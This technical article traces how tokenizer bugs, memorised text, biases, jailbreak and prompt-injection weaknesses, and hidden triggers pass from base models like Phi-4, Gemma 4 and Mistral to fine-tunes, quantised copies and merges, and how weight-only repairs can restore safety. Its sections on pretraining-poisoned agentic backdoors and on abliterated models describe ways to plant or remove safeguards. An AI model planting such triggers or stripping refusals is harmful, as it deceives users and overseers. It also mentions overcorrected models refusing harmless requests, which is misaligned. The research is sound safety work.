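Microsoft's Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, shows how such a correction can spread. Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, reported several errors in the model's tokenizer and template on 10 January 2025 in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes by Unsloth*. They found that the tokenizer used the end-of-text marker for the beginning of a text, the end of a text, and padding, although chat answers should have ended with a different token, the end-of-turn marker. The error could make stray markers appear in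 answers. Willison had noticed these while trying the model, as he reports in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*.

The padding error could also damage fine-tunes. During training, a program adds padding to short examples so that all the examples in a batch have the same length, and it leaves the padding out of the error it tries to reduce:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every position t where yₜ is not padding.

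If the padding token is also the token that ends an answer, the training program ignores the real endings along with the padding. The model then gets no training in when to stop, and may produce text indefinitely. Correcting the tokenizer's settings file later would not repair the weights of a model already fine-tuned with it.

The Hans published corrected quantised copies straight away. Microsoft took longer because it was running extra tests. On 15 January, Microsoft employee gugarosa explained in the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai* that the company was checking how the change affected when the model stopped generating text, because the end-of-text marker had appeared in Phi-4's general training. Microsoft merged the correction, probably in February.

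The tests evidently missed a problem. De Rosa's original *generation_config.json* listed two stop tokens for Phi-4, the end-of-text and end-of-turn markers, which make the program end an answer. After the correction, gugarosa's *generation_config.json* listed only the end-of-turn marker.

By mid-July 2026, Microsoft had a new pull request to restore the missing stop token. In its example, an answer ends "The capital of France is Paris.", after which the model assigned a probability of 0.72 to the end-of-text marker and 0.27 to the end-of-turn marker. A program that always chooses the most likely token would pick the end-of-text marker but keep generating unrelated text until it reached the length limit.

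### Which Phi-4 derivatives changed

Some owners of quantised copies acted quickly on the 2025 correction. The day after Microsoft merged it, eleius asked the owner of one copy, in *Update*, whether the files needed updating. The owner had already made the changes, except for the padding token, which they believed mattered only for training. bartowski's model card, *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of phi-4*, also lists the tokenizer fixes.

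The owner of an "abliterated" version, altered to refuse fewer requests, made the correction only after a user asked for it in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*. The owner replied that they had fixed the problem but had not yet had a chance to check the result.

Other copies still had different stop tokens when their *generation_config.json* files were last visible. The examples below come from the repositories of 1024m, kyr0, Parraga, tjsw, kostakoff and rootflo (where vizsatiz uploaded the file). The dates are approximate because Hugging Face shows the age of older changes only in phrases such as "9 months ago".

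| Repository | Type | Date of settings file | Stop tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024m/PHI-4-A50 | Fine-tune | January 2025 | End-of-turn only |
| kyr0/phi4-r1 | Fine-tune | Early 2025 | End-of-turn only |
| Parraga/phi4-lora | Fine-tune | March 2025 | End-of-turn only |
| tjsw/phi-4 | Copy | 2025 | Both |
| kostakoff/phi-4 | Copy of Microsoft's repository | February 2026 | End-of-turn only |
| rootflo/phi-4-AWQ, uploaded by vizsatiz | Copy of a quantised model | March 2026 | Both |

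The quantised copy at rootflo has the stop tokens from before the 2025 correction, so it should avoid the later stopping problem. The copy at kostakoff has Microsoft's corrected settings, including the new flaw. Each owner duplicated an existing repository, so the age of the settings depended on which one they chose. A recent upload date therefore doesn't show that a model has recent corrections.

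The fine-tunes by 1024m and Parraga probably got their settings from Unsloth's version of Phi-4, since they use Unsloth's padding token rather than Microsoft's. If Microsoft restores the missing stop token in its own repository, these fine-tunes will not receive the change, and their owners may miss it if they are watching Unsloth's repository instead.

The single stop token may not cause trouble in every fine-tune, because training on conversations that end with the end-of-turn marker could teach a model to use that marker consistently. No published test shows how these three behave. Six repositories are also too few to estimate how far either correction spread.

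Stop tokens have caused problems in other models too. *Configure <|call|> as an EOS token* (dkundel-openai and Cuenca) added a third stop token to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b so that the model would pause after requesting an external tool. The change took two lines in a settings file.

### Repeated template fixes in Gemma 4

Google has corrected the prompt template of its Gemma 4 models several times. As of 20 July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' commit list for the 31-billion-parameter version included four template fixes, covering tool requests, missing values and the model's record of its own reasoning. Such errors can affect performance. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, this version's score on a test of telecom customer service rose by 10.1 percentage points to 62.7% after an update, while its score on a general test of tool use rose by only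 0.4 points.

Google kept the same model name, so programs that load the current version from its repository can get the new template automatically. Quantised copies need separate updates. Google changed the template of the smaller E4B version on 15 July, and Palo Alto Networks' list for Unsloth's E4B copy shows the new template two days later. Unsloth updated its 31B copy on 18 July and its 12B copy on 24 July. Daniel Han made all three Unsloth updates, which show how quickly an active maintainer can respond but are little evidence of how owners who rarely return would act.

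Other developers copied Google's changes by hand. In spring 2026, Snider and Cladius Maximus replaced part of the template in their derivative (*fix*). bmbrowning proposed an update to Red Hat's quantised copy of another Gemma 4 model (*Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*), then withdrew it because an earlier pull request already contained the same change.

In *fix*, dimondev filed the same one-line correction separately for Google's E2B, E4B and 31B models. The existing template dropped the reasoning behind a tool request once the user sent another message. This also forced programs to recompute about 27% of the stored conversation in tasks with repeated tool use. If Google accepts the correction, the owners of quantised copies will have to update their templates again.

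A tool that comes with llama.cpp can rewrite the settings in a GGUF file, including the template, without changing the weights, so updating a template doesn't require quantising the model again.

Even after the owner corrects the file, the program that loads it may use a different template. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reported this problem with Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer. A reply suggested that the service connecting Hugging Face to Ollama was supplying a simplified template, although the model file probably contained the full one. If so, the owner of the quantised copy could not have solved the problem by correcting the file, but repairing the service could have helped users of many models.

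## Which flaws in the weights pass from base model to derivative

Researchers look for inherited flaws by running the same test on a parent model and its derivative. They do this because a flaw in the weights is visible only in what the model does, unlike a wrong stop token, which a developer can find by opening a settings file.

### Measuring inheritance

If s is the share of test cases in which a model shows the flaw, the change from parent to child is

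Δ = s_child − s_parent.

If the parent has the flaw and Δ is close to zero, the child has probably inherited it. A large fall suggests that further training happened to remove the flaw, while a large rise suggests that it introduced a new flaw or made the old one worse. But Δ is a net figure, so it can also be small because changes in opposite directions offset each other.

An experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, shows how much it can hide. They started with Meditron-7B, which its developers had made by training Llama 2 on medical texts, and fine-tuned it on medical exam questions. They then gave both versions the openings of clinical guidelines from Meditron's earlier training data, and checked whether the models continued with at least 50 tokens copied word for word. The parent did so in 8.85% of cases and the child in 7.90%.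 (One sentence in the paper has these figures the wrong way round, but the table of results for the parent confirms the order.) Combined with the overlap between the two models, the percentages fit these counts out of 2,000:

| Which model reproduced the passage | Passages |
|---|---|
| Both | 140 |
| Parent only | 37 |
| Child only | 18 |

Δ is less than one percentage point, yet the child had lost 37 of the parent's 177 passages and reproduced 18 that the parent had not. A more direct measure of inheritance is the share of the parent's failures that recur in the child:

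R = failures in both / failures in the parent = 140/177 ≈ 79%.

The recurrence rate, R, means little on its own, because a child that failed every test would score 100%. Here the child copied text in only 7.9% of all cases, so an R of 79% is strong evidence that it inherited the memorised passages. Reciting clinical guidelines is mostly harmless, but a model can reproduce private information in the same way.

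### Results by type of operation

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 105 parent–child pairs of popular text-generation models. They scored every model from 0 to 1 for hallucination (unfaithful statements about 10,000 news passages), jailbreaks (520 attempts to obtain harmful help that the model should refuse) and prompt injection (4,900 cases where the text a model is processing contains an attacker's instructions). They define the hallucination rate as the share of faithful passages but treat a higher rate as worse, so they must have meant the share of unfaithful ones.

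The fine-tuning sample is the 100 pairs with the most downloads, minus 25 in which either model lacked a prompt template. The table gives the median Δ for the remaining 75, with the range in brackets where one was reported.

| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
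| Adapters and similar methods | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The ranges leave out some outliers and probably cover only the middle half of each group. Chen and colleagues write that full fine-tuning widens the interquartile range of the risks by up to 50%, which matches the jailbreak range's width of 0.51.

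Adapters left the scores almost unchanged, so if the parent was easy to jailbreak, the child usually was too. Full fine-tuning made models more vulnerable to prompt injection, by more than test noise can explain. If the results of two models were independent, the standard error of Δ over n test cases would be at most √(0.5/n), which is about 0.01 for prompt injection and 0.03 for jailbreaks. A jailbreak change of 0.03 or 0.04 in a single pair could therefore easily be noise.

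The cause of the rise in prompt injection is unknown. Training a model to follow instructions more closely might also make it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

Chen and colleagues write in their summary that full fine-tuning amplifies risks, and later name both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their detailed results support this only for prompt injection, since the median scores for jailbreaks and hallucination both fell. Some fully fine-tuned models became much easier to jailbreak, but others became harder.

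The contrast between adapters and full fine-tuning is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from 16 pairs and 19 pairs, and the owners chose the method themselves. If people tend to use adapters for smaller changes, the purpose of the training could explain part of the difference.

The researchers tested four models quantised to 2, 4 and 8 bits. Scores at 4 and 8 bits mostly stayed close to the original's. At 2 bits, hallucination generally rose, but the jailbreak and prompt-injection scores often dropped suddenly. This contradicts the paper's summary, which lists higher jailbreak rates as an effect of low-bit quantisation, especially at 2 bits. The largest changes were in two small models, Sailor-0.5B-Chat and Sailor-1.8B-Chat, while the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters changed little. A lower jailbreak score doesn't necessarily mean a 2-bit copy is safer, because a badly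 damaged model may be unable to carry out a harmful request even when it doesn't refuse.

Chen and colleagues also tested eight merges and found that they rarely scored near their parents' average. On hallucination, two merges scored close to their better parent and another almost matched its worse one. The researchers conclude that merges tend to take on one parent's extreme. Eight merges are weak evidence for this, especially since five of the seven named in the paper belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Even if a merge were equally likely to score anywhere between its parents, half of all merges would fall in the top or bottom quarter of that range. Still, the results show that testing one parent is a poor way to predict how a merge will behave.

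Nearly all of these comparisons cover a single step from base model to derivative. Tests of six longer chains reportedly showed the same patterns in most cases.

### Whether parent and child fail on the same cases

Chen and colleagues compared overall scores, which can't show whether a child fails on the same cases as its parent. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, checked this for ten parent–child pairs of text classifiers from Hugging Face. On 100 examples from each of four review datasets, they ran six programs that try to make a classifier mislabel a text by changing it slightly, such as by replacing words with synonyms.

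The child was easier to fool than its parent in all eight pairs with the BERT architecture, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, but harder to fool in the two pairs with the Electra architecture. The paper also gives an average rise of 12.6 points, which may cover all ten pairs. The researchers suggest that Electra models are more resistant because they are originally trained to spot replaced words, but two pairs are too few to confirm this.

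When the programs fooled a parent with a version of some text, they also fooled the child on that text 78.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for texts in general. (The paper's introduction gives 71.3% instead of 78.6%.) The 78.6% recurrence rate is almost the same as Meditron's, but it is much weaker evidence of inheritance because these children were fooled so often anyway.

Some of the derivative models were also built for tasks that had little to do with the test. Judging by their names, one detects harassment in Spanish tweets and another classifies text by environmental, social and governance topics, but the researchers tested both on English reviews. The unfamiliar text may explain some of their failures.

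*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that generate text, where weaknesses found on a base model carry over better to its fine-tunes than weaknesses found on unrelated models do.

Related models also tend to have similar ordinary abilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used data on 2,934 Hugging Face models to predict which benchmark questions a given model would answer correctly. Adding information about the model's parents and children raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7–10 percentage points. A developer might be able to use a similar method to decide which derivatives to test first for a flaw, although the study covered only abilities such as mathematics and reasoning.

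### Inherited bias

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from the base model or from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for every combination. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when only the wording of the choice changes.

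The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between models. When they grouped the models by base, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them. When they grouped them by fine-tuning data, the figures were 1.24 and 1.28. The base model therefore mattered more than the data, although models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Public fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

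Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much stronger with another. A small difference between a parent and a single child may therefore be due to chance, even if the test has thousands of cases.

A test of the base model can also miss a bias that its fine-tuned derivatives will have. One of the 32 measures is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive even after the researchers swapped the datasets. Judged by Δ, fine-tuning introduced both biases, but the base model seems to have determined their direction.

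Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed a milder kind of bias through the successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B. They gave the model 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly", asking each one 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios. If DR is the share of direct answers that name the model's favourite, and FR is the share of scenario answers that name the same thing, the depth of the preference is

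π = DR × FR.

After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of scenarios, so π was 0.93. It chose 42 as a random number in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of scenarios, so π was about 0.10. The researchers called a preference deep if DR was above 0.65 and π above 0.40, and shallow if only DR passed its threshold.

The pretrained model had deep preferences on 9.8% of the requests, and the final model on 12.6%. Shallow preferences, which depend on the wording of the question, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%, so later training mostly added shallow preferences. Deep preferences were also more likely to come from the pretrained model. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model's favourite answer matched the pretrained model's for 62.3% of the deepest preferences and 20.7% of the shallowest.

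Vo and colleagues conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove than shallow ones, but this depends on the measure. When they trained an adapter on varied answers, deep preferences fell from 10.8% of requests to 6.3%, and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Deep preferences fell by fewer percentage points, but both kinds fell by about 41–42% relative to their starting rates.

Social biases can also survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that a correction developed on Llama and Mistral base models also reduced bias in their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests the bias remained in much the same place in the weights.

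However, *From Global to Local* (2025) examined CLIP models, which match images with text, and found that a model's bias before adaptation did not reliably predict its bias afterwards. The proposed explanation is that different CLIP models develop the same internal representations when developers adapt them to the same language model. But this kind of study tests whether more biased base models produce more biased derivatives, and all the derivatives could have inherited some bias without showing that pattern.

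### Memorised text and hidden triggers

The Meditron experiment covered two collections of documents and five prompt lengths. Li and colleagues report an overlap of 50% to 87%, measured as a share of all the passages that either model reproduced. The child retained 59% to 93% of the passages that the parent reproduced. Some of these figures come from very few passages. For one collection at the shortest prompt length, the percentages are consistent with the parent reproducing just 33 passages and the child retaining 25 of them.

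Memorised text can also be hidden in one model and reappear in a model derived from it. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), instruction-tuned models reproduced very little text from copyrighted books, but wrote out long passages word for word after further fine-tuning. The original base model already reproduced such text readily, so someone who compared only the instruction-tuned parent with its child would wrongly conclude that the last round of training had introduced the flaw. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) says it is well established that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorised earlier. The 18 passages that only Meditron's child reproduced may be another example, since they came from the parent's training data.

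Fine-tuning can also add private data. Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 hospital records, and it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, mostly dates, ages and names. If someone published such a model, its derivatives could inherit the patients' details. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that data memorised during fine-tuning often persists through later training on human preferences, and treats it as an open question how far developers can reverse memorisation.

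Hidden triggers may persist or vanish, depending on the trigger and the model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted triggers in the pretraining data of models of three sizes, then put the models through three stages of clean training. One type of trigger still worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model (4 billion parameters), compared with 13.1% in the smallest (0.6 billion). Another type worked for only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

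Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the triggers. The triggers also rarely worked in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the conversation format, and became effective only after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. As with belief bias, a test of the base model could have missed a flaw that its derivatives inherited.

By contrast, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning almost erased one simple kind of trigger. Its success rate fell to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, although other triggers persisted. The researchers were trying to remove the triggers, but an owner who fine-tunes on clean data for another purpose might remove one without knowing it was there.

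### Why flaws survive further training

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly. The model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and answer, also stay similar to the parent's. Tan and colleagues give this as a reason why weaknesses carry over.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on its own examples. If f measures some other behaviour, such as how readily the model gives dangerous advice, the effect of a small change δ is roughly

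f(θ_base + δ) ≈ f(θ_base) + ∇f · δ,

where ∇f is a list of how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight. If the training examples have nothing to do with the flaw, δ may barely affect the combination of weights that produces it. Clean training can leave a hidden trigger intact for this reason, because none of the examples contains the trigger. The approximation becomes unreliable when training is heavy and δ is large.

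Quantising a group of weights to 8 bits allows 256 levels, 4 bits allows 16, and 2 bits allows only 4. Rounding errors are therefore much larger at 2 bits, which fits the sudden changes in Chen and colleagues' results.

For a merge, it matters whether the flaw comes from a shared ancestor. Suppose someone averages two fine-tunes of the same base, which changed its weights by δ_A and δ_B. The result is

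(1 − t)(θ_base + δ_A) + t(θ_base + δ_B) = θ_base + (1 − t)δ_A + tδ_B.

The merge keeps the base weights in full, so averaging doesn't dilute a flaw that was already in the base. But if only one of the fine-tunes introduced a flaw, the merge contains just a fraction of the change that caused it (half if t = 0.5). That fraction may or may not be enough to produce the flaw, which could be one reason some merges behave like their worse parent and others like their better one.

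### What share of a tree inherits a flaw

No published study has tested a random sample of one model's descendants for a particular flaw, so nobody knows what share of the 11,186 recorded descendants of Mistral AI's model would inherit a given flaw.

By Chen and colleagues' figures, about 48% of the operations in the tree are fine-tuning (including adapters), 33% are quantisation and 18% are merging. Copies quantised to 4 or 8 bits probably have nearly all the flaws of the models they were made from. But a quantised copy of a fine-tune that has already lost the root's flaw won't have it either.

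Losses can add up along a chain. If every fine-tune preserved 79% of the memorised passages, as Meditron's did in one test, and the losses were independent, then after three rounds

0.79³ ≈ 0.49

of the original passages would remain. The true share would probably be higher, because passages that survive one round are likely to be the ones that the model has memorised most firmly.

The rate of inheritance also depends on the flaw. Survival of hidden triggers ranges from almost none to almost complete, while Nguyen and colleagues found that unsafe files seldom pass from base model to derivative. Fine-tuning can also introduce new flaws. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured losses of safety in a hand-picked set of public fine-tunes, and a tester who looked only at such derivatives could mistake a new flaw for an inherited one.

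A researcher could directly estimate the share of models in the Mistral tree that have a particular flaw. A random sample of about 370 models would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The sample would have to include rarely downloaded models, which Chen and colleagues left out of their risk tests. To find out where the flaw began, the researcher would also need to test each model's parent, and the grandparent too if the parent seemed free of it.

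## Repairing derivative weights without repeating the fine-tuning

If Mistral AI released corrected weights, the most reliable way to correct teknium's model would be to repeat teknium's fine-tuning on them. That requires the training data, the settings and enough computing power. Teknium may still have all three, but users of an orphaned derivative usually have only the finished weights, and most model cards that should name a dataset omit it.

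For someone with a single model, computing power is a smaller problem than missing data. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives about four hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, as an example of the time needed to train one adapter. Computing time matters more to a company with 2,000 adapters, which would need about 8,000 processor hours every time the base model changed. Neither can repeat the fine-tuning if the training data is missing, so researchers have looked for repairs that use only the weights.

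### Adding the base model's correction to the derivative

The simplest substitute is to take the difference that fine-tuning made and add it to the corrected base:

θ_new = θ_fixed + (θ_child − θ_base).

Moving the fine-tuning to the new base gives θ_fixed + (θ_child − θ_base). Since θ_fixed = θ_base + c, where c is the correction, this equals θ_child + c, which is the same as adding the correction directly to the derivative.

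The repair subtracts each old base weight from its corrected version to get the correction c, then adds c to the matching weight in the derivative. A user could download teknium's model and both versions of Mistral AI's, about 44 GB in all, and compute the result layer by layer on an ordinary computer. The user could also add c directly to mlabonne's model, two steps below Mistral AI's, without waiting for teknium to update the model in between. A cut-off derivative can be repaired only if someone kept the old base weights or the developer publishes c. If the model card names no base, a weight test can often identify it.

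Whether the repair works depends on what the fine-tuning changed. Suppose a model has only two weights and shows a flaw whenever the first is above 1. The base is (3, 2), so it has the flaw. The developer corrects it by adding (−3, 0), which gives (0, 2). Three people have fine-tuned the old base, each raising the second weight by 4 to teach it a skill.

| Derivative | Change from fine-tuning | Old derivative | After adding the correction | Result |
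|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 4) | (3.5, 6) | (0.5, 6) | Flaw gone |
| B | (2, 4) | (5, 6) | (2, 6) | Flaw remains |
| C | (−3, 4) | (0, 6) | (−3, 6) | Overcorrected |

All three models keep their skill. B's fine-tuning pushed the first weight in the opposite direction from the correction, so it cancels most of the correction. C had already lost the flaw, so the correction pushes it too far. If the flaw were a readiness to help with dangerous requests, an overcorrected model might refuse harmless ones. Flaws in real models depend on many weights, so only a test of the repaired model can show which case applies.

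Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 from those of Meta's instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a test of following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, compared with 80.5% for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Its score on competition mathematics rose only from 19.3% to 29.9%, far below the 50.3% for Meta's instruction-tuned version.

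So fine-tuning can survive a change of base. Correcting a flaw also requires that an improvement in the base survive the fine-tuning. This experiment is a poor test of that because the two pretrained models scored within about two points of each other on all six benchmarks, which left little improvement for the fine-tuning to cancel.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the predecessor of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 on Sinhala, then added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning raised the older model's score on Sinhala questions from 23.3% to 29.0%. Llama 3.1 scored 33.0% before the transfer and 32.3% after it, so it kept most of its advantage over the older model but gained nothing from the fine-tuning. In Turkish, where Llama 3.1 had no initial advantage, the transfer raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score the older model reached after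 fine-tuning.

Transfer works less well the more the base models differ. The researchers took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each on mathematics. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths problems before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from the earliest checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%.

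Correcting a base model with a short round of extra training should change its weights only slightly, so the correction should be relatively easy to transfer to derivatives. But none of these experiments tested whether a known flaw was removed from the derivatives.

If the corrected model has a different number of layers or a different width, the weights no longer correspond one to one, so the subtraction is impossible. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes a way to rotate the fine-tuning difference so that it fits a model of another width. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), Son, Jung and colleagues write that earlier such methods fell well short of direct fine-tuning, and report better results with their own.

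### Old adapters on a changed base

An adapter that doesn't specify a revision of its base receives any correction to the base automatically, which amounts to adding c without anyone checking the result. *PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that old adapters performed about as well on an updated base as newly trained ones, but later tests have been less favourable.

Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four successive rounds of further training, on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. After each round, they attached the original model's adapter to the updated model. This combination always scored lower than the original model with the adapter, but higher than the updated model alone. The drop from the original score was smallest after the fourth round, when the model had received the most training, so the amount of training alone doesn't predict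 the size of the drop.

The researchers also varied the strength of the two parts, using αc + βδ in place of c + δ. On a task that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, accuracy was 35.6% with both at full strength and 77.2% with α = 0.6 and β = 1.9. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 52.4% to 73.4% with α = 0.3 and β = 1.8. They chose these values for task accuracy. If c were a safety correction, applying only 0.3 of it could bring much of the flaw back, so anyone who tunes the strengths should measure the flaw as well as task accuracy.

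Many answers can also change even when average accuracy falls only modestly. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to tag films as each of 19 users would, then moved them from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and it fell for 18 of the 19 users. The adapters gave wrong tags to 23% of the films they had tagged correctly before the move.

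Apple avoided silent mismatches by tying each version of its adapter training tools to one version of its on-device language model, so app developers had to retrain their adapters whenever the model changed. When one developer asked for the next operating system's tools in a discussion of Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

### Training a replacement on the old model's answers

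Another option is to use the old fine-tuned model as a teacher. The Heirloom system runs it on a set of inputs, saves the answers, and trains a new adapter on the new base to give the same ones. For film tagging, it saves the old model's probability for each of 15 tags and minimises

KL = Σ p_old(tag) × log [p_old(tag) / p_new(tag)],

which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the top tag alone, because they also show which other tags the old model considered likely.

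Only answers pass between the two models, so the models can have different layers and vocabularies. In three upgrades to a new generation of models, the new adapters kept the old models' accuracy and came within 1.7 points of adapters retrained on the users' own tags. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the whole process took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

Someone with an orphaned derivative could do the same without its training data if they had inputs typical of its task. Heirloom generally did worse with public or generated inputs than with inputs the user had saved. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) had earlier reported moving adapters between models with almost no loss using generated data, so how well generated inputs work may depend on the task.

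The new adapter could learn the flaw along with the skill. This is unlikely when the outputs are just 15 film tags, but a general chat model's answers may contain the same false statements or dangerous advice that the correction was supposed to remove. The person making the repair would have to filter out such answers or use only inputs from the derivative's special subject. Heirloom's tests measured task performance, not inherited flaws.

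### Safety vectors

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a base model's refusals of dangerous requests. Repairing the derivative then doesn't require waiting for a corrected base model, because the original already refuses those requests.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, isolate that behaviour by deliberately making an unsafe copy. They train the safe model on harmful questions paired with helpful answers, then subtract:

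δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_unsafe.

Adding a fraction γ of this safety vector to a fine-tuned model's weights gives the repaired version, θ_child + γδ_safe. This method, called RESTA, needs one short training run per base model, and the same vector works for many derivatives.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for five purposes (following instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, plus programming and mathematics), then repaired each result with γ = 0.5. On 550 harmful questions, the repair reduced the full fine-tunes' average rate of harmful answers from 22.2% to 4.7%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. For adapters, the rate fell from 33.6% to 13.2%.

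The 100 questions used to make the vector came from that same set, but harmful answers also fell sharply on three other sets. The repair lowered task scores by 0.5% for the full fine-tunes and 2.4% for the adapters. All four safety tests consist of harmful questions, so they can't measure whether the repaired models refuse too much.

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested RESTA on models fine-tuned on harmful answers, where it did much worse. On a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18% to 99%. On one fine-tuned on 500 examples from another dataset, it raised the share only from 10% to 15%, and on one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from a third, the share fell from 11% to 8%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the share never rose above 10%. *EnchTable* (2025), a variant designed to interfere less with the derivative's task, did little better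 in these tests.

A stronger correction works better but does more damage. Li and colleagues applied the same range of strengths to two models, one trained on harmful answers and one on summarising conversations. As the strength increased, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the second model's task score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. This is a hard test because it uses one strength for both models, whereas a user with a single derivative could choose the strength to suit it.

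TRACE trains a patch to cope with different amounts of damage to a model's safety. It alternates many times between a training step that makes the base model less safe and one that adjusts the patch to restore refusals without harming ordinary tasks. The finished patch is a small adapter that works on full fine-tunes of the same base. In all 12 combinations of model and harmful training data, at least 94% of answers were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's.

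The test tasks were summarising, writing database queries and school maths, none of which involve requests that look dangerous. A patch could pass all these tests even if it made a model refuse every question about poisons, including a worried parent's. The researchers leave such borderline requests to future work. They designed TRACE for companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep the weights private. But anyone who downloads a patched model from a hub can subtract the patch.

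### The Safety Direction Adapter

Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology avoid training altogether in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They run a safe base model on harmful and harmless prompts and record the numbers inside each layer at the end of the prompt. The average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v for each layer. The patch then changes the layer's weights W by

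ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

For an input x, the layer's output Wx becomes Wx + λv(v·Wx). The output's component along v grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and the rest stays the same. With λ = 0.2, the value for small models, a component of 5 becomes 6. The model should therefore react more strongly to signs that a request is harmful. Han and Takahashi calculate ΔW from the base model's weights, so the factor is only approximate for a fine-tuned model.

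For a small model, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The result is an adapter that users can attach to, or remove from, any fine-tune of the same base model.

To measure the damage from fine-tuning, Han and Takahashi tested nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, including each family's safe original. Their 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts in four areas: general safety, misuse for cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning. They used about 60% of the prompts to find the directions and the rest for scoring. The table gives average changes in points, and higher scores are always better.

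| Area | Llama: fine-tuning | Llama: patch | Qwen: fine-tuning | Qwen: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −4.9 | +8.5 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Cyberattacks | −4.8 | +2.9 | −2.3 | +9.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.1 | −1.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | 0.0 | −9.2 | +0.7 |
| Average | −4.2 | +2.3 | −7.7 | +2.8 |

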